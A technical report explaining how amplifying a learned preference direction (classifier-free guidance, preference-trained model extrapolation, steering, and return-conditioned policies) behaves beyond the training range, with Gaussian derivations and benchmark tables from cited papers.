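# Amplifying a learned preference direction beyond the range seen in training

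## What it means to amplify a learned preference direction

Amplifying a learned preference direction means taking a difference that training put into a model and applying more of it than training did. Many generative models can provide a pair of predictions to compare, either with and without a text prompt or from before and after preference training. The difference between the two predictions is the preference direction, and it roughly represents "more of what people preferred". Engineers enlarge this difference, add it back, and often get better output than the trained model gives by itself, but enlarging it too much makes the output worse.

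Image generators show both effects. The user types a prompt and sets a guidance scale, which multiplies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) compares pictures of rare concepts at different guidance scales. At 1 or 2, the pictures lack fidelity and match their prompts poorly. At 9 or 10, above the usual setting of 7 for Stable Diffusion 3, artifacts appear and shapes distort.

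Automatic scores can miss the decline. *Guidance Matters* (2026) gives the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse" to another generator, Stable Diffusion XL, at scales 5.5, 10, 15 and 20. The four images score 31.45, 32.23, 32.57 and 32.60 on HPS v2, a model that predicts which images people will prefer. The score is only a proxy for people's preferences, and here it rises even though image quality starts to degrade as the scale increases.

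### The common form

One line of arithmetic covers all of these methods:

result = reference + w × (preferred − reference)

The reference is the prediction without the prompt, or the model before preference training. The formula returns the reference when the amplification weight w is 0, and the preferred version as trained when w is 1. Values in between blend the two. Above 1, the formula extrapolates, giving the reference a negative coefficient. For example, at w = 5 the result is five times the preferred prediction minus four times the reference.

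In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) applied this arithmetic to an image generator's predictions. They trained one network to predict both with and without a class label by deleting the label from a random share of the training examples. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to policies, the rules by which an agent picks its actions, in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*. In *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025) applied it to two versions of an image generator, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied it to the weights of language models in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*.

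Ho and Salimans, like Zheng and colleagues, measure only the extra distance beyond the preferred version, so 0.5 in their notation corresponds to w = 1.5. A related technique adds a steering vector, multiplied by a steering coefficient, to a language model's internal activations. This coefficient is on a different scale from w, since a coefficient of 1 need not reproduce any trained model.

### Scores, rewards and the density that amplification aims at

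A generative model represents a probability density p(x) over possible outputs x, which is higher where outputs are more likely and integrates to one. The score, which is the gradient of log p(x), gives the direction in which a small change to x raises its density fastest. Dieleman (2022) notes in *Guidance* that multiplying the density by a constant doesn't change the score, so the score can be computed without knowing the constant that makes the density integrate to one.

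During training, a diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to real images in varying amounts. Up to a scale factor, that prediction is the score of the noisy images. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, then repeatedly evaluates the score, takes a small step along it, and lowers the noise level. Some samplers also add a little fresh noise at every step, while deterministic ones add none. Flow models predict a velocity instead of a score, but the two are linearly related, so the same amplification formula applies.

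Preference training starts from human judgements. People compare outputs, and engineers fit a reward model R(x) that predicts their choices. They then adjust the generator to raise R while charging it for moving away from the reference model. The charge is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. The distribution that best balances reward against the charge has an exact form:

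p_pref(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp(R(x)/β)

Each output's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference and one earns β more reward, it becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With a smaller β, the same difference in reward shifts the probabilities further from the reference.

Amplification has a simple meaning in these terms. The weighted sum of two scores, (1 − w) times the reference score plus w times the preferred score, is itself the score of

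p_w(x) ∝ p_ref(x)^(1−w) p_pref(x)^w

The amplified density is the reference density times the ratio p_pref/p_ref raised to the power w. Substituting the exact form of p_pref gives p_ref(x) exp(wR(x)/β). Jin and colleagues point out that sampling with weight w is therefore equivalent to training with a KL penalty of β/w. A model trained at β = 0.3 and amplified at w = 3 behaves like one trained at β = 0.1, with no further training. They checked this on a one-dimensional flow model whose base distribution had peaks near −2.5 and 2.5. With a reward of 0.1x and β = 0.3, the samples closely followed the predicted curves at several weights.

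The equivalence assumes that training reached its optimum. It also works in reverse, since any pair of models defines an implicit reward, β log(p_pref/p_ref). Amplification multiplies this implicit reward, which reflects whatever training changed in the model and may differ from the reward the engineers intended.

### Three Gaussian examples

The consequences can be calculated exactly for Gaussians, which are an exponential family. *Annealed Importance Sampling with q-Paths* (2020) states that, for two members of the same exponential family, the natural parameters of the weighted product are the weighted sum of the original parameters, with the same weights. For a Gaussian, the natural parameters are 1/variance and mean/variance.

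Let the reference have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the preferred data have mean 1. Only the variance of the preferred data varies between examples.

If that variance is also 1, the amplified distribution has mean w and variance 1. At w = 5, its mean is four standard deviations above the mean of the preferred data, and only about three preferred examples in 100,000 lie that far out. The implicit reward is linear in x, so it has no peak, and every increase in w moves the output further in the same direction.

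With a preferred variance of 0.5, the amplified mean is 2w/(1 + w) and the variance is 1/(1 + w). The mean rises from 1 at w = 1 to 1.67 at w = 5 but never passes 2, because the implicit reward is now a downward parabola that peaks at x = 2. As w grows, the output concentrates around that peak and becomes less varied.

With a preferred variance of 2, the parabola opens upward, so the implicit reward grows without limit in both directions. The product has a finite total only if the reference's tails shrink fast enough to offset that growth, which requires w below 2. The mean is then w/(2 − w) and the variance is 2/(2 − w). These are 3 and 4 at w = 1.5, and 19 and 20 at w = 1.9. At w = 2 and above, the total is infinite, so the product can't be normalized into a valid distribution.

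*Optimizing Hierarchical Image VAEs for Sample Quality* (2022) derives the general condition for one dimension. In this report's notation, w divided by the preferred variance must exceed (w − 1) divided by the reference variance. This condition can fail only when the preferred data have a larger variance than the reference data, and if the difference is small, it fails only at large w. For example, with a preferred variance of 1.1 and a reference variance of 1, the condition holds for w below 11.

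Whether a direction still works when amplified thus depends on the shape of the two distributions as well as the distance between them. The preferred mean is the same in all three examples, and the results at w = 1 do not show how differently they behave at w = 5.

### Why real samplers miss the target

Amplified scores are meant to produce samples from the density p_w, but diffusion samplers generally produce a different distribution because they apply the formula separately at every noise level. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, explain that adding noise to two distributions and then taking their weighted product gives a different result from taking the product first and then adding noise. The amplified scores therefore don't correspond to any known noising process, so the usual guarantee that reversing the process recovers the target no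 longer holds.

They worked out a case in which reference and preferred data both have mean 0, with variances 2 and 1. The target variance is 2/(1 + w), or 0.33 at w = 5. At the same w, a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step produces a variance of 0.22, and the deterministic sampler produces 2^(1−w), or 0.06. Both sharpen the distribution more than intended, and the deterministic sampler's variance shrinks exponentially as w grows.

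*Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) gives an exact expression for the deterministic sampler's error. The sampled density equals the target times a correction, which accumulates the squared gap between the two scores along the sampling path and includes a factor of w(w − 1). That factor is 0 at w = 1, 0.75 at w = 1.5 and 20 at w = 5. The correction has no effect when the score gap is the same at every x, because it then scales all outputs equally. Of the three examples, only the one with equal variances meets this condition.

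Solving the deterministic sampler's equation for the three examples, with exact scores and a start from pure noise, shows how much this matters at w = 5:

| Preferred variance | Target distribution | What the sampler produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean 5, variance 1 | mean 5, variance 1 |
| 0.5 | mean 1.67, variance 0.17 | mean 2.33, variance 0.03 |
| 2 | none exists | mean 14.3, variance 32 |

In the second row, the sampler exceeds the target's upper limit of 2. In the third, there is no target to reach, but the sampler still returns definite numbers, so an engineer who checks only for crashes would not notice the problem.

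Experiments and theory with more complicated distributions give similar results. Ho and Salimans directly computed and plotted the amplified density for three neighbouring Gaussian classes. The probability for each class moved away from the other two, and most of it was concentrated in a smaller region. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) reports that at w = 5 the clouds of samples become too narrow and some samples land where the original data had little probability. *What does guidance do?* (2024) reports that, in a test on a two-part Gaussian mixture, larger weights pushed samples further out and made some sampling runs diverge numerically.

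Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved a case closer to practice. Their preferred distribution has several Gaussian clusters, while the reference is a single Gaussian with the same spread as each cluster. They argue that this fits real generators, whose predictions are much cruder without a prompt than with one. Amplification multiplies each cluster's distance from the reference centre by w, which exaggerates the features that set the cluster apart. It also skews the samples toward the single output that the sampler would produce from zero starting noise. This skew is limited, so the samples keep some of their diversity.

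If they are right that the prediction without a prompt comes from a cruder fit, then the direction from that prediction to the prompted one leads toward better-drawn images as well as closer matches to the prompt. Part of the benefit of amplification may therefore come from moving away from a poor model.

### Three ways of leaving the training range

Researchers describe several quite different operations as going beyond the training data, and the Gaussian results apply directly to only some of them.

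An engineer can give a model a condition value that no training example had. For example, if a policy learned from recorded games labelled with their final scores and takes a desired score as input, the engineer can enter a score higher than any in the records. The outcome then depends on how the network generalises to an unfamiliar input, not on the formula, and training constrains that generalisation very little.

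Guidance multiplies the difference between two predictions, one made with a prompt and one without. The network met both conditions in training, and the extrapolation happens in arithmetic outside it. In a diffusion model, this only partly keeps the network's inputs within the range seen in training, because each amplified step supplies the input for the next. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) notes that at large guidance scales the values of the half-finished image can leave the interval from −1 to 1 that contains all the training data. The network then has to predict from images unlike any it trained on. Extrapolating a language model's weights also multiplies a difference, but it produces a new network with weights that never occurred during training.

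The remaining operation, steering, adds a vector to a language model's activations partway through the computation. If the vector's coefficient is large enough, the later layers receive a state that no text could have produced, even with an ordinary prompt and unchanged weights.

### When going further gives more of what was wanted

The formula multiplies everything in the gap alike, so it cannot be used to determine when a larger w still yields more of what people wanted when they expressed the preference. Preferred examples often share a spurious feature, a property that nobody was asking for, such as greater length. If preference training made long answers 1.5 times as likely relative to short ones of equal merit, the target density at w = 5 makes them 1.5^5, or about 7.6, times as likely. A bias too small to notice in the trained model can therefore dominate the amplified one. Zheng and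 colleagues warn that their own method strengthens any spurious features in the weight difference along with the reward signal.

Even a clean direction becomes less reliable farther from the training data, because training estimates the ratio p_pref/p_ref only where there are examples. In the equal-variance case at w = 5, half the outputs fall in a region that contains only three of every 100,000 preferred examples. The straight-line reward is correct there only because the example assumes Gaussians. Human preferences need not fit that assumption, and people who like a somewhat brighter picture may well dislike a much brighter one.

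Amplification also cannot add what the direction lacks. *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) compares video clips generated from the same starting noise at different guidance scales. Every scale tested above the default of 4.5 repaired more failures than it caused. But no scale helped with prompts containing a negation, and none had a net effect on prompts about the order of events, though the colours still grew more saturated.

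## Image generators at high guidance scales

Nearly all large image generators use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced to amplify the effect of a label or prompt. Researchers have measured the damage at high guidance scales in detail and proposed several competing explanations.

### How classifier-free guidance works

During training, engineers replace the prompt with an empty one in a random share of the examples, usually 10 to 20% according to *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024).

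Generation usually takes dozens of steps. Each step goes as follows:

1. The network reads the noisy image and the prompt, and predicts the finished image. Call this conditional prediction C.
2. The network reads the same noisy image with an empty prompt and makes an unconditional prediction, U.
3. The sampler computes U + w × (C − U).
4. The sampler blends a little of that result into the noisy image, which lowers the noise, and starts again.

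The expression in step 3 equals C + (w − 1) × (C − U). At a guidance scale of 7, the sampler overshoots the conditional prediction at every step by six times the gap between the two predictions. Users can also replace the empty prompt with a negative prompt, which describes what they don't want, and the formula then pushes the image away from that description.

Guidance adds computing time mainly because it requires a second run of the network. In *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024) report that one run of the Stable Diffusion XL network takes about 130 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, while the guidance arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond.

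### What high scales gain and lose

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion XL for a Rembrandt painting of a raccoon at guidance scales of 2 and 16. The images at 2 varied widely but had fuzzy details, while those at 16 were crisp but very similar to each other and oversaturated.

Jiang and Ma measured the trade-off on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 captions from a collection of everyday photographs and only eight sampling steps:

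| Guidance scale | Caption match (CLIP) | Predicted preference (ImageReward) | Saturation | Distance from real images (FID) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.15 | −0.50 | 0.21 | 74.4 | 6.54 |
| 7 | 31.29 | −0.10 | 0.26 | 67.7 | 5.40 |
| 11 | 31.38 | −0.03 | 0.32 | 68.7 | 5.18 |
| 15 | 31.29 | −0.06 | 0.38 | 71.6 | 5.27 |
| 19 | 31.01 | −0.18 | 0.43 | 74.9 | 5.43 |
| 23 | 30.64 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 82.3 | 5.67 |

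The CLIP model rates how well an image fits its caption, and the ImageReward model predicts how much people will like the image. Saturation is the average strength of colour, which was 0.33 in the real photographs. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of the generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, since poor images and missing variety both raise it. The diversity score estimates the number of distinct images among 16 generated from one prompt.

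As the guidance scale rises, caption match, predicted preference and FID all improve and then worsen. FID is best at a scale of 7, and the other two are best at 11. Saturation starts below that of real photographs and passes it between 11 and 15, so moderate guidance makes the colours more natural and strong guidance oversaturates them. Jiang and Ma attribute the rise in diversity at high scales to colour distortion and broken structures, which make images differ without adding meaningful variety.

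The best scale depends heavily on the model and the goal. In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report that ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 3.5 falls from 0.835 at a scale of 4 to −0.659 at 15. For EDM2, a family of models that generate images from one of ImageNet's 1,000 class labels, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found the best FID at a scale of 1.4 for a small version and 1.2 for the largest.

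Text-to-image users work at much higher scales because they usually want one good picture that fits the prompt, and a lack of variety doesn't show in a single picture. Bradley and Nakkiran add that people may judge generated images better than the real data. People may therefore prefer a scale that makes the images less faithful to the training data.

### Where the unnatural colour comes from

Sadat and colleagues treat the conditional prediction C as a vector of pixel values. They split the gap C − U into a part parallel to C and a part orthogonal (at right angles) to it. Adding more of the parallel part multiplies every value in the picture by the same factor, much like turning up the contrast. For example, if the parallel part points the same way as C and is 3% as long, a guidance scale of 15 multiplies the predicted picture by 1 + 14 × 0.03, or 1.42.

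In a test that guided with one part at a time, the parallel part raised saturation and barely changed quality, while the orthogonal part improved quality without oversaturating the image. The evidence for this is a set of example pictures. The measurements are for a fuller method, adaptive projected guidance, which shrinks the parallel part, caps the length of the gap, and subtracts a share of the previous steps' updates. On the small EDM2 model at a scale of 4, it lowered saturation from 0.46 to 0.33 and FID from 10.42 to 6.49.

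Their ablation makes the parallel part look less decisive. When they removed the projection but kept the cap and the subtraction, saturation was still only 0.37, so those two components alone achieve most of the improvement in colour. This suggests that the overall size of the update matters as well as its direction. It doesn't refute their explanation, because the cap also shortens the parallel part.

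Stable Diffusion works on a latent, a compressed array of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels. Jin, Xiao and colleagues generated images for 100 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and found that the average length of the latent vector grows with the guidance scale, and that longer latents decode into more saturated images. They also proved that if a cluster in a mixture of Gaussians lies at an outer corner of the whole arrangement, the deterministic sampler always ends farther out with guidance than without it, given the same starting noise.

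Their remedy rotates the prediction toward the prompt by at most 60 degrees, instead of extrapolating in a straight line. At a guidance scale of 15, it scored 0.940 on ImageReward, compared with −0.659 for ordinary guidance and 0.691 for the method of Sadat and colleagues. The latter may have scored lower partly because an orthogonal push also lengthens the prediction. A push half as long as the prediction makes it 12% longer.

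The prediction's length can't be the whole explanation either, because turning the prediction too far toward the prompt ruins a picture even when its length is limited. When Jin, Xiao and colleagues removed the limit on rotation, ImageReward at a scale of 8 fell from 0.970 to −0.782, although their formula still kept the prediction from growing by more than about 41%.

Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, tested which parts of the image signal produce oversaturation. Low frequencies hold broad areas of colour and brightness, and high frequencies hold edges and texture. Song and Lai deleted the high frequencies from both predictions before applying guidance, but the images were still oversaturated. Deleting low frequencies from regions where they changed slowly from step to step reduced the oversaturation. Deleting them from regions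 where they changed quickly did not, and it sometimes wrecked the image.

They explain this by accumulation. Increases and decreases cancel in regions where the adjustments fluctuate, but the adjustments add up in regions where every step pushes the same way. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and each of 20 steps adds 0.01. The pixel ends at 0.7, but if each addition were five times as large, it would end at 1.5, well above the maximum.

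Their correction halves the low-frequency signal inside the amplified gap over most of the image. On Stable Diffusion 3 at a scale of 10, it lowered saturation from 0.44 to 0.37, while the method of Sadat and colleagues reached 0.42. Restricting the correction to the slowest-changing regions, those identified in the deletion test, left saturation at 0.44, but it also changed the correction's strength, so the comparison isn't a clean test. The only evidence for the narrower claim about those regions is pictures, and the paper that proposes the correction calls accumulation only a "possible root cause".

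These explanations overlap, because a steady push in one direction over a broad area of colour will often lengthen the prediction, and much of that push may be parallel to the prediction. Each proposed remedy also weakens the whole update in some way, so a drop in saturation can't show which explanation is right. Measurements of the drop also differ. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 at a scale of 10, Sadat and colleagues report that their method lowers saturation from 0.36 to 0.27, but Song and Lai, using their own sampling settings, measured a drop from 0.35 to only 0.33.

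### Why the images become alike

Loss of variety seems to have a different cause. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (Zhao and Schwing, 2025) revisits classifier guidance, an older method in which a separate classifier estimates the probability that a noisy image belongs to the wanted class, and the sampler moves the image to raise that probability. Classifier-free guidance does the same without a separate classifier, because by Bayes' rule the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores is the gradient of log p(class | image).

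Zhao and Schwing trained small models on one-dimensional data with two narrow clusters, at −1 and 1. The paths from noise to data were nearly straight without amplification, but classifier-free guidance at a scale of 2.5 bent them strongly away from zero, the decision boundary where both classes are equally likely. When a separate classifier provided the guidance, replacing a good classifier with a poor one sent many samples to the wrong cluster, even though the starting noise and diffusion model stayed the same.

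They argue that images near a boundary are ambiguous and hard to learn, so avoiding them raises quality and narrows the range of results. This argument explains the trade-off between fidelity and diversity but doesn't address colour. It also shows why class probability is a poor target on its own. Jin, Xiao and colleagues point out that if two classes are centred on −1 and 1, a sample at 1,000 belongs to the second class with near certainty but resembles nothing in it.

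The sampler adds to the loss by failing to reach the amplified density. In an example from Bradley and Nakkiran, the amplified density itself would do no harm. The data form two clusters at −3 and 3, and the prompt selects the one at −3. Because the clusters barely overlap, the conditional density is about twice the unconditional density throughout the selected cluster. Raising a constant ratio to a higher power changes nothing after normalisation, so the amplified density is almost identical to the ordinary conditional density at any guidance scale.

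At high noise levels, however, the two clusters overlap and the ratio varies from place to place. Guidance then pushes samples away from the unwanted cluster, and the later steps don't fully undo the push. Bradley and Nakkiran tried two samplers, one that adds fresh noise at each step and one that is deterministic. Both missed the centre of the selected cluster, and the deterministic one also produced a lopsided distribution.

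Bradley and Nakkiran also worked out what the noise-adding sampler does instead. In the limit of very small steps, each step is equivalent to two moves:

- **A prediction** takes an ordinary denoising step toward the conditional distribution, with no amplification.
- **A correction** takes one step of Langevin dynamics, which moves a sample toward higher density and adds a little noise. It heads for the amplified density at the current noise level, with a weight of 2w − 1 instead of w.

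At w = 5, the correction therefore moves the sample toward a weight of 9, but a single step is too short to reach it. When Bradley and Nakkiran ran more corrections at each noise level of Stable Diffusion XL, image quality tended to improve and guidance had a stronger effect. With enough corrections, some images were good even at w = 1, which suggests that the sampling procedure is partly responsible for the poor quality of unguided images. Their equivalence doesn't cover the deterministic samplers that most people use.

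Jiang and Ma tested a deterministic sampler on ten points around a circle, with a condition that doubles the probability of four neighbouring points. The amplified density gives those four equal probability at every scale, but the sampler, using exact scores, did not produce them equally often. At a scale of 3, the least common of the four appeared 67% as often as the most common, and at a scale of 9, only 10% as often. The two at the ends of the group, which border the less likely points, nearly disappeared, as Zhao and Schwing's account would predict.

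They trace the imbalance to the early, noisy steps. In a standard noise schedule, noise changes about 200 times as fast at the noisy end as at the clean end, so a constant guidance scale has far more influence early on, when the sampler sets the layout and main colours. Shifting guidance toward the cleaner steps, while keeping the total amount the same, raised the ratio at a scale of 9 from 10% to 81%.

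### Model error or guidance itself

High guidance scales can cause damage even when the network's predictions contain no error, so better training alone would not fix it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed this with a one-dimensional example in which the wanted class has two peaks and exact formulas replace the trained network. At a scale of 6, guidance at every noise level carried the paths well outside the data during the noisy steps, and one of the two peaks almost vanished from the results. Switching guidance off at high noise restored both peaks.

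*Adaptive Diffusion Guidance via Stochastic Optimal Control* (Azangulov, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) proves a seemingly opposite result, that guided samples always stay within the support of the conditional data. The support is the set of outputs that the true distribution for that prompt can produce. The proof assumes exact scores, data confined to a bounded region, a class with positive probability, a limit on the guidance weight, and a sampler that adds noise and runs in continuous time.

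The proof bounds the KL divergence of guided samples from unguided ones. The bound is the largest extra weight, w − 1, times log(1/p), where p is the share of the class in the data. A finite divergence means that guidance can't place samples where the unguided sampler would never place any. But the bound is too loose to rule out losing a peak. For a class that makes up a thousandth of the data, the bound is about 35 at w = 6, while losing one of two equal peaks produces a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69.

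The two results are compatible because the proof concerns where samples can land, while the example concerns how often they land in each place. They also assume different samplers, since Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used a deterministic one. An image within the support can still look unnatural. If the training data contain a few garish posters, an equally garish image may lie within the support, and guidance could produce such images far too often without contradicting the theorem.

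According to Jin, Xiao and colleagues, *What does guidance do?* concludes that even a small error in the scores can carry samples far from the support when the guidance weight is large enough. Azangulov and colleagues add that strong guidance can push samples into regions of low probability, where the network has learned the scores poorly. Amplification thus moves samples to regions where the network makes larger errors, and it also multiplies the errors.

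Model error also helps explain why guidance is useful. In the example with exact predictions, guidance could only do harm because there were no errors to correct. Bradley and Nakkiran trained a small network on a distribution with one dominant cluster and many minor ones, and it learned accurate scores only near the dominant cluster. At a guidance scale of 3, samples gathered near that cluster, and the trained network's output came closer to what exact scores would give. Guidance hid the network's errors by keeping samples away from the regions where it made them, but this also lost the minor clusters.

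Better training alone would not restore the lost variety, because the loss occurs even with perfect predictions. The cause of the excess colour is less certain, because nobody has exact scores for real photographs. However, the theorem by Jin, Xiao and colleagues about outward drift assumes exact scores, so at least some of the excess colour would probably remain after better training.

### Evidence from the remedies

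If guidance is harmful in the early steps, removing it there should help. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues searched for the best range of noise levels on ImageNet images at 512 × 512 pixels. For the largest EDM2 model, they obtained the best FID by guiding only 6 of the 32 steps, all at middle noise levels. Compared with guiding every step, this lowered FID from 1.81 to 1.40 and raised the best scale from 1.2 to 2.0. The total extra weight (the scale minus 1, summed over the guided steps) hardly changed, from 32 × 0.2 = 6.4 to 6 × 1.0 = 6, so the gain came from the timing of the guidance rather than from a reduction in its total amount.

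On Stable Diffusion XL at a guidance scale of 16, limiting guidance to the middle half of the steps kept the images crisp, made them much more varied and reduced colour saturation. Extending guidance to noisier steps simplified the layouts and oversaturated the colours again. Tests that switched guidance on or off at one step at a time consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that it builds up over consecutive steps.

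Avoiding the noisy steps helps, but Jiang and Ma found that a very large scale in the middle of the schedule still does damage. They confined guidance to the middle 60% of the schedule and raised its strength to keep the total constant, so a nominal scale of 23 became nearly 38 in that range. FID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 worsened from 82.3 to 110.9. Their own schedule also concentrates guidance at intermediate noise levels, but varies it smoothly. With the same total, it reached an FID of 74.5, and its images had a saturation of 0.33, matching that of real photographs.

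Galashov, Pokle and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, trained a network to set the guidance weight from the prompt and the current and next noise levels, so that guided samples would match real images with the same amount of noise. FID improved, which is further evidence that a single constant weight causes part of the mismatch. A variant in the 2025 preprint instead trains the network on a reward for the predicted clean image. With caption match as the reward, the learned weights made images fit their prompts better, so the right amount of amplification depends on what the engineer wants to optimise. *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a way to learn a scale for each noise level when the guidance comes from an explicit function, such as the distance from the visible part of a damaged photograph.

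Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, changed only the reference in the guidance formula. They argue that ordinary guidance both strengthens the prompt's effect and moves away from a poorer model, as the work of Pfrommer and colleagues also suggests. The unconditional prediction is poorer because the network has to cover every class with a small share of the training. The small EDM2 model has an FID of 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without them.

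To isolate the second effect, they used as the reference a smaller, less trained version of the same model that sees the same label. They call this autoguidance:

| FID on ImageNet at 512 × 512 | Small EDM2 | Largest EDM2 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | 1.91 |
| Ordinary guidance | 2.23 | 1.81 |
| Ordinary guidance at middle noise levels | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | 1.25 |

Autoguidance also lowered the FID of the small model without labels, which has no prompt to strengthen, from 11.67 to 3.86. Limiting it to middle noise levels made the results somewhat worse, so amplification in the early steps is not harmful in itself. The harm ordinary guidance does in those steps seems to come from comparing a prediction made with the prompt to one made without it. These tests used scales of about 2, and at most 4 in a text-to-image model, so they don't show how autoguidance behaves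 at 15.

To test which differences between models are worth amplifying, Karras and colleagues then deliberately damaged the small model. They randomly disabled 5% of the main model's internal units, which raised its FID from 2.56 to 4.98, and 10% of the reference's, which raised it to 15.00. Guidance with this pair at a scale of 2.25 brought FID back to 2.55, as good as the undamaged model. Adding different amounts of extra noise to the two models' inputs gave a similar recovery. But when one model had disabled units and the other had noisy inputs, no scale above 1 helped. Extrapolating from the worse model to the better one repaired the damage only when both had the same fault to different degrees, because the difference between them then pointed away from that fault.

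## Asking a policy for a higher return than its data contain

Guidance uses conditions that appeared in the network's training data, but in reinforcement learning engineers can also request a return higher than any in a policy's training data. The return is the total reward earned over a trajectory, which is one recorded run of states, actions and rewards. Engineers label each trajectory with its return and train a policy to predict the recorded actions from the state and the label. They then run the policy with the label set to a high return.

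The idea began with upside-down reinforcement learning and reward-conditioned policies, both from 2019, as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) recount in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*. Those methods let an agent collect new experience while it learned. The Decision Transformer (2021) applied the idea to offline learning, where the policy learns only from a fixed set of records. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to process the recent history of states, actions and returns. A simpler design, RvS, uses only the current state and the average reward per step still to be earned.

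An engineer runs such a policy by entering a target return. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received, so the label gives the reward still needed to reach the target. If the target is 100 and the policy earns 3 on its first step, the label on the second step is 97.

With unlimited data, training produces this policy:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β is the behaviour policy that generated the records, and g is the requested return. The formula multiplies β's probability of taking action a in state s by how often g followed that action, relative to how often it followed s overall. If no trajectory from s earned g, the fraction is zero divided by zero, so the formula is undefined and the policy's response depends on how the network generalises.

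### Requests above the best recorded return

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) tested both designs on records from three simulated robots (a hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah"). Each robot has three datasets. The medium data come from a policy about a third as good as an expert, the medium-replay data come from the training history of such a policy, and the medium-expert data come in equal parts from a medium policy and an expert.

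In a first test with the walker, RvS handled requests for high returns well when trained on the medium and medium-expert data. On the medium-replay data, where most trajectories had low returns, its performance dropped quickly once the requested return passed a certain point. The Decision Transformer stayed stable on all three datasets. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that it was ignoring the unfamiliar requested returns, which it receives as inputs separate from the states. They therefore merged each requested return with its state so that the network could no longer separate the two. The modified version followed the requests closely, and its performance fell quickly when they went out of range. The original is stable because it barely responds to such requests, so requesting a higher return doesn't improve its performance either.

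They then compared four target returns for RvS on the walker: 0.8 and 1.0 times the best return in the data, and 1 and 2 times the expert's return. The best target was 0.8 times the highest recorded return on the medium data and 1.0 times on the other two datasets. Finding the right target requires trying the policy out, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

Their remedy is to draw high-return trajectories more often in training and to add copies of the top 5% of trajectories with their labels raised to at least the best return in the data. The policy must predict the original actions for these copies, so it learns to act as in the best trajectories when the requested return is too high. The table shows normalised returns for several datasets when the target is the expert's return. A score of 100 matches the expert.

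| Dataset | RvS | RvS with the remedy | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium | 73.3 | 73.6 | 71.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 |

Raising the labels matters most where RvS collapses. On the half-cheetah's medium data, raising the labels alone lifted the score to 40.7, while changing only how often each trajectory appears in training lowered it to 4.0. It also matters which trajectories get raised labels. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the labels of all trajectories, the policy did poorly on the walker's medium-replay data because it learned to copy the actions of weak trajectories when asked for a high return.

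A policy with the remedy can still exceed the best return in its data. On two Atari games, Qbert and Seaquest, the researchers requested five times the best recorded return, and the policy earned much more than that best return. Its scores were only 19.1 and 1.4, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. Plain imitation, with no return label, scored 17.3 and 2.1, so the high request probably contributed little.

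*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more favourable case with a diffusion world model, which predicts how a situation will unfold given a requested return. Across nine robot tasks from the same benchmark, the requested returns that gave better performance were usually higher than any in the data. The model's predictions were also generally more accurate with such requests. Requesting a return above those in the data is therefore not harmful in every design, though a world model serves a different purpose from a policy, which must choose the next action.

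### The ceiling set by the best trajectory

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved how far a policy can fall short of the return it was asked for. If a task has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In this bound, ε limits the chance that any one step turns out differently from its usual result. α is the share of trajectories that earned exactly the requested return, measured from the starting state where that share is smallest. In a fully predictable environment, ε is zero and the policy achieves any return that the data cover. With a little randomness, the bound loosens as the requested return gets rarer in the data. For H = 10 and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.4 if α = 0.5. If α = 0.001, the bound is about 100, which is ten times the largest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. If the requested return is higher than any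 in the data, α is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

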